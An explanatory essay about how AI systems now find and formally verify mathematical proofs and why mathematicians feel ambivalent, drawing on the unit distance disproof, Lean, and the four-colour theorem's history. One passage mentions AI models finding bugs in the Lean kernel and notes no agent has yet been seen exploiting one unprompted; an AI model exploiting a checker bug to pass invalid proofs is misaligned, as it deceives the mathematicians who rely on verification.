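# Why mathematicians have mixed feelings about AI tools that speed up proof and research

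## How mathematicians work and what AI now does for them

Mathematicians settle questions with proofs, which are arguments that derive a new statement from established facts without gaps. Until recently, people found almost all proofs themselves and used computers mainly for calculation. AI systems can now search for proofs, check them and write them up, and in 2026 they solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Many mathematicians use these systems and are glad of the time they save. Some refuse to use them, and a good number use them while worrying about what they will do to mathematics and the people who make their living from it. The worry is hard to understand without knowing how mathematicians produce results and what they gain by doing so.

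### From open problem to textbook

An open problem is a question that mathematicians have stated but not answered. A conjecture is a precise statement that they believe is true but have not proved. The unit distance problem is an example of both. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a rescaled grid that gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. Because log log n grows slowly to infinity, the extra term in the exponent shrinks slowly to zero, and the count grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

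Someone who takes up such a problem reads what others have tried, works through small cases, guesses at a strategy and breaks it into lemmas, which are smaller statements that each need their own proof. This can take a month or a decade, and often fails. If it works, the author writes a paper and posts it publicly before review as a preprint, usually on a server called arXiv. A journal then asks specialists to referee it, which in mathematics can take a year or more. Meanwhile the author travels and gives talks.

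Talks matter more than an outsider might expect. In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the geometer Thurston observed that one specialist can often explain a significant new proof to another in minutes. The same proof fills an hour's talk, and then a paper of 15 or 20 pages that takes a colleague hours or days to read. Face to face, people draw, gesture and interrupt. In a paper, the writer has to translate all of that into symbols and the reader has to translate it back. Over the following years, other people shorten the proof, generalise it and identify its key idea, until it takes up perhaps two pages of a textbook. Digestion is a convenient name for this work of turning a correct proof into ideas that people understand, teach and reuse.

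On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model had found arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) unit pairs, where δ is a positive number that does not change as n grows. OpenAI had not trained the model specially for mathematics. The model produced the disproof when OpenAI tried it on a batch of Erdős's problems.

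The idea came from algebraic number theory, a field far from geometry. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. After rescaling, some of these numbers have absolute value 1, and adding one of them to a grid point gives another grid point one unit away. So a number system with more elements of absolute value 1 gives more unit pairs. The model replaced Erdős's numbers with an infinite sequence of ever larger number systems that have many such elements. It used methods that number theorists had developed long before for other purposes.

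Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* called this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation.

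The model produced the proof, and people did most of what came after. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a version that nine mathematicians checked and simplified. One of them, Will Sawin, noticed that a step in which the model had used many prime numbers needed only one, and the group judged the original argument "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect. They also traced its ingredients to earlier work by particular number theorists, so readers can tell whose ideas the result rests on. Their short proof yields a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and Sawin separately raised it to 0.014. Later, Thomas Bloom and three other mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture. Bloom had asked in the companion paper whether the AI proof taught anyone something new about the problem, and his answer was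 "a moderated yes".

AI has therefore sped up some stages far more than others. Finding relevant papers, proving, checking and writing up all go much faster than they did two years ago. AI can also help simplify and explain an argument, but a person still has to understand it, and people read no faster than before. Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, complained to Quanta Magazine about 100- to 200-page papers whose proofs an AI has generated, checked and written up, and which no human has read or will read.

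### What a career rests on

Mathematicians judge one another largely by which theorems they can prove and how many, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025). Hiring committees look at a candidate's papers and at letters from experts who explain how hard the results were to get. Priority, the credit for proving something first, matters a great deal, and a mathematician who later proves the same theorem by the same method may have nothing to publish.

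Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, had been feeding batches of Erdős problems to a chatbot. Barreto posted what they believed was the first solution of such a problem by AI alone. Within hours, on Christmas morning 2025, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper. The problem was minor, but Barreto still called the experience "gut-wrenching".

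Besides proving theorems, mathematicians build theories, write good explanations and pose questions that others work on. *Math after AI* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that solving open problems may not even be the most important thing they do, and that the profession's ways of judging people are, fortunately, inefficient enough to let other contributions survive. But it is much easier to point to a solved problem than to a good explanation, and a young mathematician without a permanent job has reason to care about that difference.

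Doctoral students also train by working on open problems. A supervisor typically suggests one that is small enough to finish in a few years and close enough to known methods that a beginner has a chance. The answer may interest only a few dozen people, and much of the point is what the student learns while working on it. Thurston recalled arriving at graduate school without really understanding what a proof was, and learning gradually from seminars, papers and conversations with other students. Problems of this size are also the ones that AI systems learned to solve early.

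### Language models, formal proofs and Lean

These systems are large language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions, write code and construct arguments. For hard problems, companies run many copies at once. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) compares this arrangement to a research team: the system draws on published mathematics, proposes a strategy, splits it into smaller claims and works on them in parallel, while some copies supervise others and drop the dead ends.

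This process does not guarantee that the output is true. In early 2026, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto described the typical failures in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. A model would cite a published theorem as though it were stronger than it is, or make a fatal mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Models have improved a good deal since, but a referee who receives 150 fluent pages still has no quick way to tell whether the argument is sound.

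Formal proof offers a way out. This is a proof written so that a computer can check every step, down to the basic rules of logic. Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use Lean, a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Its library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, and any new proof can cite them. A toy example adapted from de Moura's *Lean* (2026), a conference talk, shows what the language looks like:

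```
def IsOdd (m : Nat) : Prop := ∃ j, m = 2 * j + 1

theorem odd_times_itself (m : Nat) : IsOdd m → IsOdd (m * m)
```

The first line defines a whole number m as odd if m = 2j + 1 for some whole number j. The second states that if m is odd, then so is m × m. The proof takes the j that makes m odd and multiplies out (2j + 1)(2j + 1) to get 2(2j² + 2j) + 1, which has the required form, with 2j² + 2j in place of j. In Lean, each step must follow from what came before by an explicit rule. If one does not, the proof fails to compile, even if it looks persuasive on paper.

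If the author had mistyped the definition as m = j + 1, every whole number from 1 upwards would count as odd. The theorem would then mean only that the square of a positive number is positive, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Lean checks that the proof proves the formal statement, so a person still has to judge whether that statement matches what the author meant.

Real mistakes can be subtler. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An obvious one-line version in Lean uses "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it.

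A competent reader spots that one at once, but others take much more work to check. The company Axiom Math used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that the code managed to prove it.

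Buzzard's post lists three more questions to ask when told that Lean has checked a proof: does the code compile, does it prove that statement rather than a similar one, and is the proof valid? For the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic mathematician proved with AI in November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all three.

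Every proof in Lean depends on a small core program, the kernel, so a bug there could let an invalid proof compile. In 2026, AI models found a series of bugs in the kernel and in rival checkers. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes the response: more independent checkers, 36 at the latest count, and some with a formal proof of their own correctness. Breitner, who wrote one of these checkers, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked.

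In 2026, AI reduced the human labour needed to produce formal proofs. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took roughly 20 work-years of human labour. In September, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines that its AI had written in 11 days. These are different theorems, so the ratio means little, but the drop in labour is clear. Buzzard had been leading a human effort to formally prove Fermat's Last Theorem on a five-year grant. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he congratulated the company. He also said, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. People had known the theorem was true since the 1990s.

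Researchers have also formalised the unit distance proof in Lean. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a 14,831-line version that takes two older theorems as given. The researchers compared its statements of those theorems with the original sources by hand.

### Four ways to use the tools

When mathematicians say they use AI, they may mean searching the literature, checking an argument, filling in a lemma or handing over the main problem. People feel differently about some of these uses than about others.

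The more than 20 mathematicians who spoke to Understanding AI at their world congress in July 2026 most often mentioned using AI to search the literature (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, used to have to read 500 pages of a textbook to find out whether an unfamiliar theory would help him. Now an AI system points him to the results he needs, and he is more motivated to read them. A search can also reveal that a problem listed as open has already been solved. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 problems marked as open on Bloom's website. The model solved four and found old, forgotten solutions to nine more.

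Ernest Ryu of UCLA told Quanta Magazine (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026) that he began by using a language model to check his lecture notes, where it sometimes found an error and sometimes a simpler proof. AI can also help check work more rigorously by formalising it. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains that a 100-page paper on differential equations tends to have five or six nearly separate parts that must fit together at the end. Having AI formalise results along the way creates checkpoints, which let the author take bigger risks. Taylor says he was probably the worst student in his Lean course, but he found that about ten hours of class had taught him enough to confirm that the AI had formalised his papers correctly.

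A project called First Proof tested how well AI fills in lemmas. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their own unpublished papers and gave everyone a week to prove them. OpenAI's model appeared to prove five and Google's six, and together they proved perhaps eight. Litt told Scientific American that they also produced thousands of pages of garbage. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal that July, expects a stable division of labour in which people supply theories and ideas and AI does the technical details, though what counts as "technical details" will shift as the systems get stronger.

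The boundary may not hold even for a single paper. Ravi Vakil of Stanford and two colleagues sketched a proof and had a Gemini system fill in the details, an arrangement like Deng's. But they had got the new idea for the sketch from an earlier AI proof of a simpler case, thanks to its clarity. "Is it due to us? Is it due to the model?" Vakil asked Quanta Magazine. He thought he would have found the proof eventually, then said he wasn't sure.

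When AI takes on the main problem, a person may still do a good deal of the work. Ryu spent about 12 hours over three days on a question, open since 1983, about an optimisation method. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs, but he saved the correct fragments and fed them back to it until he had proved a simplified case. The full result took a few more days. For the unit distance problem, the model generated the mathematics in one go, and people then checked it and improved the writing.

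Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon told Understanding AI that people "feel less threatened" by AI as a powerful search engine than by AI that proves results directly. This is what one would expect given how careers work. Search helps mathematicians solve their own problems, but if AI solves a problem first, they lose the credit for solving it and whatever a student might have learned by working on it.

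### The pace, and a puzzle

All this happened quickly. In July 2025 AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with problems that have known answers. The unit distance result came ten months later. Pagel, a mathematician writing at the end of November 2026, counted how many famous problems had been solved each year since 2015, using Wikipedia's page of unsolved problems and some help from Anthropic's model Claude. The count was about three a year up to 2025, none of them solved with AI, and 13 for 2026, all solved with AI. Wikipedia had so far listed ten of those 13.

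The count is rough because it depends on what Wikipedia's editors consider notable, and one of the 13 is a candidate theory of quantum gravity, which most people would call physics. It also leaves out failures. Adamczewski and Bloom recorded them in *FrontierMath Erdős*, which gave five AI systems the same 68 open Erdős problems and a budget of $300 for each. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, solved 3%, or about two problems, and the others solved none. That test took place around September, and its small fixed budget made it harsher than one where a company chooses its own problem and spending. Even though the count is rough and leaves out failures, a jump from none to 13 doesn't look like noise.

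AI tools also save mathematicians time. Geordie Williamson, an Australian mathematician, told Quanta Magazine that he can do an experiment in 20 minutes that two years earlier would have taken him two weeks. But even the people who build the tools have reservations. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write that they are generally optimistic about AI but "deeply concerned" by calls to formalise everything as fast as possible.

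Mathematicians can accept that AI works and still have mixed feelings about it. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems over his career, called the unit distance solution an outstanding achievement and thinks that many, maybe most, good mathematicians will use AI. But he has given up on Erdős's problems because, now that AI solves them, "there is no point anymore", he told Quanta Magazine. If he had wanted only the answers, he would have had every reason to continue with the better tools. Stubbornness may explain the reaction of people who deny that AI works. Saha, a researcher who treats AI as a productivity tool, predicts in The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* that some academics will stay sceptical to the end, like John Henry, the folk hero who worked himself to death racing a steam drill.

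## The four-colour theorem and the wish to understand

Mathematicians had a similar argument 50 years ago about whether an answer is enough. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four-colour theorem using more than a thousand hours of computer time. Many mathematicians disliked the proof and raised objections that people now raise to AI proofs. Enough time has passed to see which of those objections lasted.

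### Ruling out the smallest exception

By the four-colour theorem, any map whose countries are each in one piece can be coloured with four colours so that countries sharing a stretch of border, not just a point, get different colours. Francis Guthrie noticed in 1852 that four colours were enough for the counties of England and asked whether this was true of every map. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) recounts that the barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. Percy Heawood found a mistake in it 11 years later, but Appel and Haken built on Kempe's ideas.

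Kempe argued by contradiction. He supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with as few countries as possible. Four colours would then be enough for any map with fewer countries. Kempe wanted to show that such a map cannot exist.

We only need to consider maps where exactly three countries meet at each corner. Leonhard Euler's formula relating the numbers of countries, borders and corners implies that every such map has a country with five or fewer neighbours. If that country has two or three neighbours, we can colour all the other countries first, because there are fewer of them. The neighbours use at most three colours, so a fourth is free for the remaining country.

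Four neighbours take more work, because they may use all four colours. Suppose they are red, blue, green and yellow, in that order around the middle country. The red neighbour belongs to a chain of connected red and green countries. If this chain does not reach the green neighbour, swapping red and green all along it turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the middle country. If the chain does reach the green neighbour, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. Swapping blue and yellow on the blue neighbour's side then turns that neighbour yellow and frees blue.

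To handle a pentagon, a country with five neighbours, Kempe made two colour swaps at once. Heawood showed that the swaps can interfere with each other. Pentagons required a different argument, which nobody completed until 1976.

### What people did and what the computer did

The new argument replaced the pentagon with larger clusters of countries, which mathematicians call configurations. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map that could be the smallest exception contains at least one of them. A configuration is reducible if any four-colouring of the rest of the map extends to it, perhaps after swapping some colours. The smallest exception cannot contain a reducible configuration, so finding an unavoidable set made up entirely of reducible configurations proves the theorem.

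To show that a set is unavoidable, Appel and Haken used discharging, a method due to the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch. Wilson illustrates it with an early result: if every country has at least five neighbours, somewhere a pentagon touches another pentagon or a hexagon. Suppose this never happens. Give each country with k neighbours a charge of 6 − k, so a pentagon gets 1, a hexagon 0, a heptagon −1 and so on. Euler's formula implies that the charges add up to 12.

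Now let each pentagon give a fifth of a unit to each of its neighbours, all of which have seven or more sides. Pentagons and hexagons end up with zero. A heptagon can become positive only if at least six of its seven neighbours are pentagons, but then two of those pentagons touch, contrary to the assumption. An octagon starts at −2 and gains at most 8/5, and countries with more sides end up even lower. So no country has a positive charge, which is impossible because the total is still 12.

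Proving reducibility involves a different kind of work. In 1913 George Birkhoff showed that a diamond of four pentagons is reducible. The diamond is surrounded by a ring of six countries, which can be coloured in 31 essentially different ways. Sixteen of these colourings extend to the diamond directly, and the other 15 do so after some colours are swapped. A person can check this by hand, but the number of colourings roughly triples with each country added to the ring. A ring of 14, the largest in Appel and Haken's proof, has 199,291. Appel and Haken estimated that checking the computer's output for one of the harder configurations would take a person about five years of 40-hour weeks.

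Heesch had expected some 10,000 cases. He and others collected reducible configurations and hoped to assemble an unavoidable set from them. Haken started with the unavoidable set instead. He and Appel designed a discharging procedure whose leftover configurations looked likely to be reducible, and when one turned out not to be, they changed the procedure. They did the final version, which had 487 rules, by hand, going through about 10,000 neighbourhoods of countries to confirm that the rules worked. Meanwhile, the computer tested about 2,000 configurations for reducibility. Their preprint listed 1,936 of these, and the paper published in 1977 listed 1,482, after they removed repeats and configurations that contained others.

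People designed the argument and the computer worked through cases, though the division was not strict. While they were still experimenting in 1975, their program combined the tricks they had given it into strategies they would not have tried. They later wrote that it "began to teach us things".

### Doubts that later checks answered

That August, Haken presented the proof to a packed lecture hall in Toronto. Donald Albers, who was there, had expected a great ovation but heard polite applause. In a report that Wilson quotes, Albers said that one mathematician after another was uneasy about the computer's role. They suggested that the hundreds of pages of printout hid an error, and Albers thought some of them hoped so.

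The proof contained errors, but they did not invalidate it. Before the announcement, Laurel Appel, one of the children the two men had recruited to help, found about 800 mistakes in 700 pages of detailed working. Most were typos, and repairing the rest took five days. In the early 1980s a rumour spread that the proof had a serious flaw. It probably started with a mistake that a German student, Ulrich Schmidt, had noticed. Haken needed two weeks to fix it, and nobody has found a worse one.

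In 1994 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check Appel and Haken's proof. They gave up after a week and spent a year finding their own, along the same general lines. They had worried most about the discharging, which Appel and Haken had done by hand rather than by computer, and which nobody had independently checked in full. The new proof, published in 1997, has 633 configurations and only 32 discharging rules, and a computer handles both parts. Anyone can rerun it at home in a few hours. Georges Gonthier then turned it into a formal proof of about 60,000 lines, using a proof checker called Coq. People usually date this to 2005, though Wilson puts it in September 2004. The formal proof left little reason to fear a hidden error.

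The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko had raised a different objection in 1979. He argued that a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that the conclusion follows. Nobody can do this with the four-colour proof, because the claim that all the configurations are reducible rests on a computer run. Tymoczko compared relying on the computer to relying on Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician so brilliant that others come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. There are good reasons to trust the computer, but they come from physics, engineering and experience with other machines. He concluded that accepting the theorem means accepting that some mathematical knowledge depends on something like an experiment.

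Ted Swart, who had been close to a proof of his own in 1976, replied that all mathematical truths can reasonably be regarded as a priori, meaning knowable without experiment, however people arrive at them (Swart 1980). He added that people who check long proofs by hand get tired and make mistakes, whereas computers do not get tired. Mathematicians were also used to relying on results they had not checked themselves. Thurston recalled learning as a student that he could cite generally accepted theorems without reading their proofs in full.

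Gonthier's formal proof answers Tymoczko only in part, because checking it takes another computer run. But it reduces what a reader has to take on trust, since someone who trusts Coq needs to examine only the definitions of "map" and "four-colourable", not the thousands of cases. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives a new proof that hands more cases to the machine. The proof uses more than 8,200 configurations, which no human needs to look at, and the computer covers more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods by sorting them into groups. The group used a computer wherever the code was simpler to understand than the same case analysis by hand, so readers survey the program and let a machine run it.

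### The complaint that remained

Ian Stewart, who writes about mathematics for a wide audience, did not dispute that the proof was correct, but he complained that it did not explain why the theorem is true. "The answer appears as a kind of monstrous coincidence", he wrote. The proof produces an unavoidable set of reducible configurations but gives no further reason why one should exist. Appel agreed that a clean and elegant proof would be nicer.

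Neither the 1997 proof nor the formal one helps explain why the theorem is true, because both produce a set of configurations in the same way. Robin Thomas helped make the proof shorter and more reliable than earlier versions, but he wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998) that the theorem was "not yet fully understood".

In his 1994 essay, Thurston said he thought the controversy reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubt about the theorem or the proof. He compared it to people getting access to a computer for the first time, printing out the first 10,000 primes, and then realising that they did not really want the list. He argued more generally that mathematicians should measure their success by whether their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics, not by whether it meets a quota of theorems.

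Thurston's example of understanding was the derivative. One can think of it as the slope of a curve, as a speed, as the best straight-line approximation near a point, or as a formal statement about ε and δ. These are logically equivalent, but Thurston remembered absorbing each as something new and then spending time reconciling it with the others. A reader who works through the 1,482 configurations in the four-colour proof doesn't gain comparable understanding.

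Thurston's account of the reaction in 1976 is too simple. Albers heard a good deal of doubt about the proof in Toronto, and Robertson and his colleagues thought that doubt persisted in 1994, the year Thurston's essay appeared. But if doubt had been the main trouble, the complaints should have died down once later proofs removed it. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) still describes the theorem as one of the most famous problems that haunt researchers after being solved. Thurston was wrong about some of the critics, but he correctly identified the lasting complaint, which was that the proof didn't help people understand why the theorem is true.

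Thurston also had a personal stake in the argument, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes. In 1993, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised him for announcing a major result about three-dimensional spaces with "beautiful but insufficient hints" of how to prove it. He was defending work that he had conveyed largely through lectures, notes and conversation. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn answered that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience to what others need. That seems fair, since someone outside Thurston's circle could not drop by his office to ask about a missing step and needed a complete proof on paper. Thurston insisted that he did not want the standard of proof weakened.

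One reaction to Appel and Haken's proof concerned the incentive to find a better one, rather than doubt or understanding. The head of a mathematics department refused to let them meet his graduate students because they had settled the problem by "a totally inappropriate means". He argued that no first-rate mathematician would now work on it, since he could no longer be the first to solve it, so a decent proof might never be found. Thurston saw students leave foliation theory, one of his fields, partly for a similar reason.

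The department head was partly right. According to Inoue and colleagues, every known correct proof still uses a computer. Wilson thinks a proof by hand along Appel and Haken's lines is almost certainly out of reach, because any unavoidable set of reducible configurations must include some with a ring of at least 12 countries. Nobody knows whether a short proof of another kind exists. If none does, that is because of the theorem itself and is not the fault of the people who first proved it.

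But good mathematicians did come back to the problem. Earlier proofs show that every map has at least one place where it can be simplified. Inoue and colleagues showed that the number of such places grows in proportion to the size of the map, and that they occur even in large regions where the charge is zero throughout. A computer can therefore colour a map of n countries in time proportional to n log n, while the best earlier method took time proportional to n². The same idea may help with maps on other surfaces. Mathematicians were able to improve the method of an unilluminating proof, although getting this far took them 50 years.

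### Gowers's forecast

In a 2000 essay that came out of a Tel Aviv conference on the future of mathematics, Timothy Gowers predicted what would happen when computers could do more than check cases. One section is titled "Will Mathematics Exist in 2099?" *The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) reproduces part of a conversation that Gowers imagined between a mathematician and a computer two or three decades later. The mathematician asks whether, for large N, any set containing a fixed fraction of the numbers from 1 to N must include three that are equally spaced. The computer replies that it must, since the spacing could be zero. After the mathematician rules this out, the computer suggests an approach that does not help. It then produces a useful example, the set that begins 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 11, 13, 14, and notices that large parts of it are shifted copies of other parts. Gowers meant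 to show a computer being very helpful without doing anything particularly clever.

He thought such computers might bring a golden age, with machines doing "the boring bits" and people contributing deeper ideas. In passages that The Decoder quotes, he added that the golden age was unlikely to last long. He expected that during the next century computers would become good enough at proving theorems that pure mathematical research would be "completely revolutionized".

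In April 2026 a group at Carnegie Mellon announced in *Doubly Saturated Ramsey Graphs* that the golden age was beginning. They had combined language models, formal proof and SAT solvers (programs that search huge numbers of logical possibilities) to solve a problem in Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. A month later OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture with an idea that no person had given it. Gowers had imagined the two stages coming one after the other, but they arrived almost together.

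Gowers had seen some of this coming. At a symposium on computer-guided mathematics, he said that in the extreme case computers might put mathematicians "out of business", according to G-Research's *An interview with Sir Timothy Gowers*. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, a July 2026 blog post about a declaration on AI and mathematics, he described watching GPT 5.6 Pro solve two problems on its first attempt. He liked both problems and had thought hard about them with younger collaborators, who had put them to the model with his approval. He wrote that it "felt very strange and not particularly pleasant", but he was also quite pleased to have the solutions. He had felt much the same when other people solved problems he was fond of.

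He was sadder about his own research on automatic theorem proving. He had hoped his more traditional methods would extend the range of problems a computer can solve, but language models had overtaken them. He still sees value in the work but finds it harder to justify to others.

His main worry is for mathematical culture. He asks readers to imagine a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. All the books and papers would survive, but nobody would know what to do with them, and reviving the subject would take decades. He thinks AI could have a similar effect if people lose the motivation to spend years becoming experts. The literature would grow enormously while the community that understands it disappeared. His worry follows from Thurston's view, as reported in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), that mathematics exists only in a living community that spreads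 understanding.

### How far the comparison goes

*Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) uses the four-colour theorem as a precedent for AI proofs. It argues that a machine can certify that a deep conjecture is true, but someone must still reorganise their understanding until the result seems natural. If a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990, mathematicians would have known that the theorem was true but would still have had to discover everything that made the real proof important. The history since 1976 gives this argument some support. Certifying the four-colour theorem beyond reasonable doubt took almost 30 years, and people still wanted a better proof.

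The four-colour theorem is a poorer guide to proofs in which AI supplies the idea. Appel and Haken understood their strategy before they ran the computer, because they had devised it. With the unit distance problem, people had to learn the strategy from the model's proof, and they managed to simplify it and use related techniques elsewhere. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which says that in any network that stays connected when any single link is cut, one can choose loops that together use every link exactly twice. Noga Alon remarked in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) that "surprisingly, the proof is short". So an AI proof need not be a monstrous coincidence. Gowers adds that language models are already often good at explaining the ideas in a proof, which the machines of 1976 could not do.

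This makes the department head's worry more serious. In 1976 a mathematician who disliked the computer proof could still hope to be the first to find a good one, and that is harder if AI finds the short proof and explains it too. Heesch had worked on the four-colour problem for more than 40 years and was very distressed when Appel and Haken solved it with a method that was essentially his. He still had results they could use, and he later sent Haken his own list of 2,669 reducible configurations, with supporting data.

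## Struggle, skill and the evidence on learning with AI

People can fail to solve a problem, as Heesch did, and still learn a great deal from trying. Many mathematicians think they learn mainly by being stuck. If they are right, an AI system that gets them unstuck in minutes may keep them from learning as much. In 2026, 25 Fields medallists stressed the value of such effort in an open letter about AI. Gowers did not sign it, for other reasons, but he agreed that people learn a lot from thinking about a problem whether or not they solve it.

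### A failed attempt on Fermat's Last Theorem

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls hearing about Fermat's Last Theorem when he was around 11 and making a fairly serious attempt to prove it. He began with n = 3, the claim that two positive cubes never add up to another cube. He did not know that Euler had proved this case more than 200 years earlier. To make it easier still, he looked only at neighbouring cubes and tried to see why the difference between them is never a cube. He wrote down some differences and stared at them, and at some point he took the differences of the differences:

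```
1     8     27     64     125
   7     19     37     61
      12     18     24
          6      6
```

None of the numbers in the second row is a cube, but Gowers could not see why. The third row goes up by 6 each time, so the fourth row is constant. This felt like progress, and he tried other powers. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 have differences 3, 5, 7 and then 2, 2. Fourth powers take four rounds and end in 24, 24. The final numbers 2, 6 and 24 are 2 × 1, 3 × 2 × 1 and 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which mathematicians write as 2!, 3! and 4!. Gowers found by experiment that if you start with nth powers and keep taking differences, you eventually reach n! repeated for ever.

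The rule follows from a little algebra that he did not yet know how to use for this. The difference between (n + 1)³ and n³ is 3n² + 3n + 1. Taking differences again gives 6n + 6, and then 6. Each round lowers the highest power by one and multiplies the number in front of it by the old power, so a cube picks up a factor of 3, then 2, then 1. Much the same happens in calculus, where differentiating x³ three times gives 3x², 6x and 6.

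None of this proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Even a proof that neighbouring cubes never differ by a cube would have covered only the case where the largest of the three numbers is one more than one of the others. But when Gowers's teachers reached difference sequences and polynomials (expressions such as 3n² + 3n + 1), he understood them much better than he would have without those "happy hours playing around with them".

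He warns that the story is reconstructed from a few traces of memory half a century later. The boy in it also went on to win a Fields Medal, and nobody can say how well he would have understood polynomials anyway.

Established mathematicians describe something similar in their own research. A long proof contains many lemmas that take hours or weeks to prove but may not need much creativity, so it is natural to hand them to a machine. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that this might free him to look at the bigger picture, but that his understanding comes "from getting your hands dirty". Litt expected that he would still understand new results holistically without knowing every detail. He did not like the prospect and said he would have to come to peace with it.

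Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who directs the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics, has decided to keep AI out of his thinking. In IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, he compares mathematical ideas to children, who need years of care to grow. He develops his ideas without AI for the same reason he does not want it to educate his children. He also tries to avoid reading AI-generated text.

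People have worried about tools in this way before. Socrates thought that writing would weaken people's memories. Isaac Newton disliked the new algebraic methods in geometry and claimed that people who used them could not really understand what they were doing. Mathematicians now depend on both writing and algebra. Newton had a point, though. Jeremy Gray of the Open University told Quanta Magazine that someone who slogs through the algebra is "working blind in a way", without the picture that a geometric argument provides. Mathematicians gave up some of that picture but gained calculus and much else. Whether to use a tool that weakens a skill therefore depends partly on how much people still need the skill and whether they can judge the tool's output without it.

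### Does struggling first help?

Deskilling can mean that an expert loses an ability because a tool does the work, or that a novice never acquires it. People may also mistake what they can do with the tool for what they can do alone. Researchers have looked for all three harms in experiments with school pupils, university students, programmers and doctors. Research mathematicians have so far mainly reported their own experience.

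Gowers's story raises the question of whether it is better to try a problem before being taught how to solve it, which education researchers were studying long before chatbots. Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur of ETH Zurich combined the results of 53 studies, with 166 comparisons, in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (2021). In each comparison, one group of students worked on a problem about a new concept before having a lesson on it, and another group had the lesson first.

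The students who tried the problem first learned more than those who had the lesson first, by 0.36 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical student who tried the problem first did better than about 64% of the other group. The advantage was larger, up to 0.58 standard deviations, when teachers closely followed the principles of what Kapur calls productive failure, in which students attempt a problem they will probably not solve and the lesson then builds on their attempts.

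Gowers learned about difference sequences in this order. But the studies tested struggle followed by teaching, and a researcher working on an open problem has no teacher who knows the answer. The studies are therefore better evidence for setting hard problems in a course than for leaving a doctoral student stuck for two years. They also suggest that researchers could work on a problem first and then use an AI proof as the lesson, though nobody has tested whether that works.

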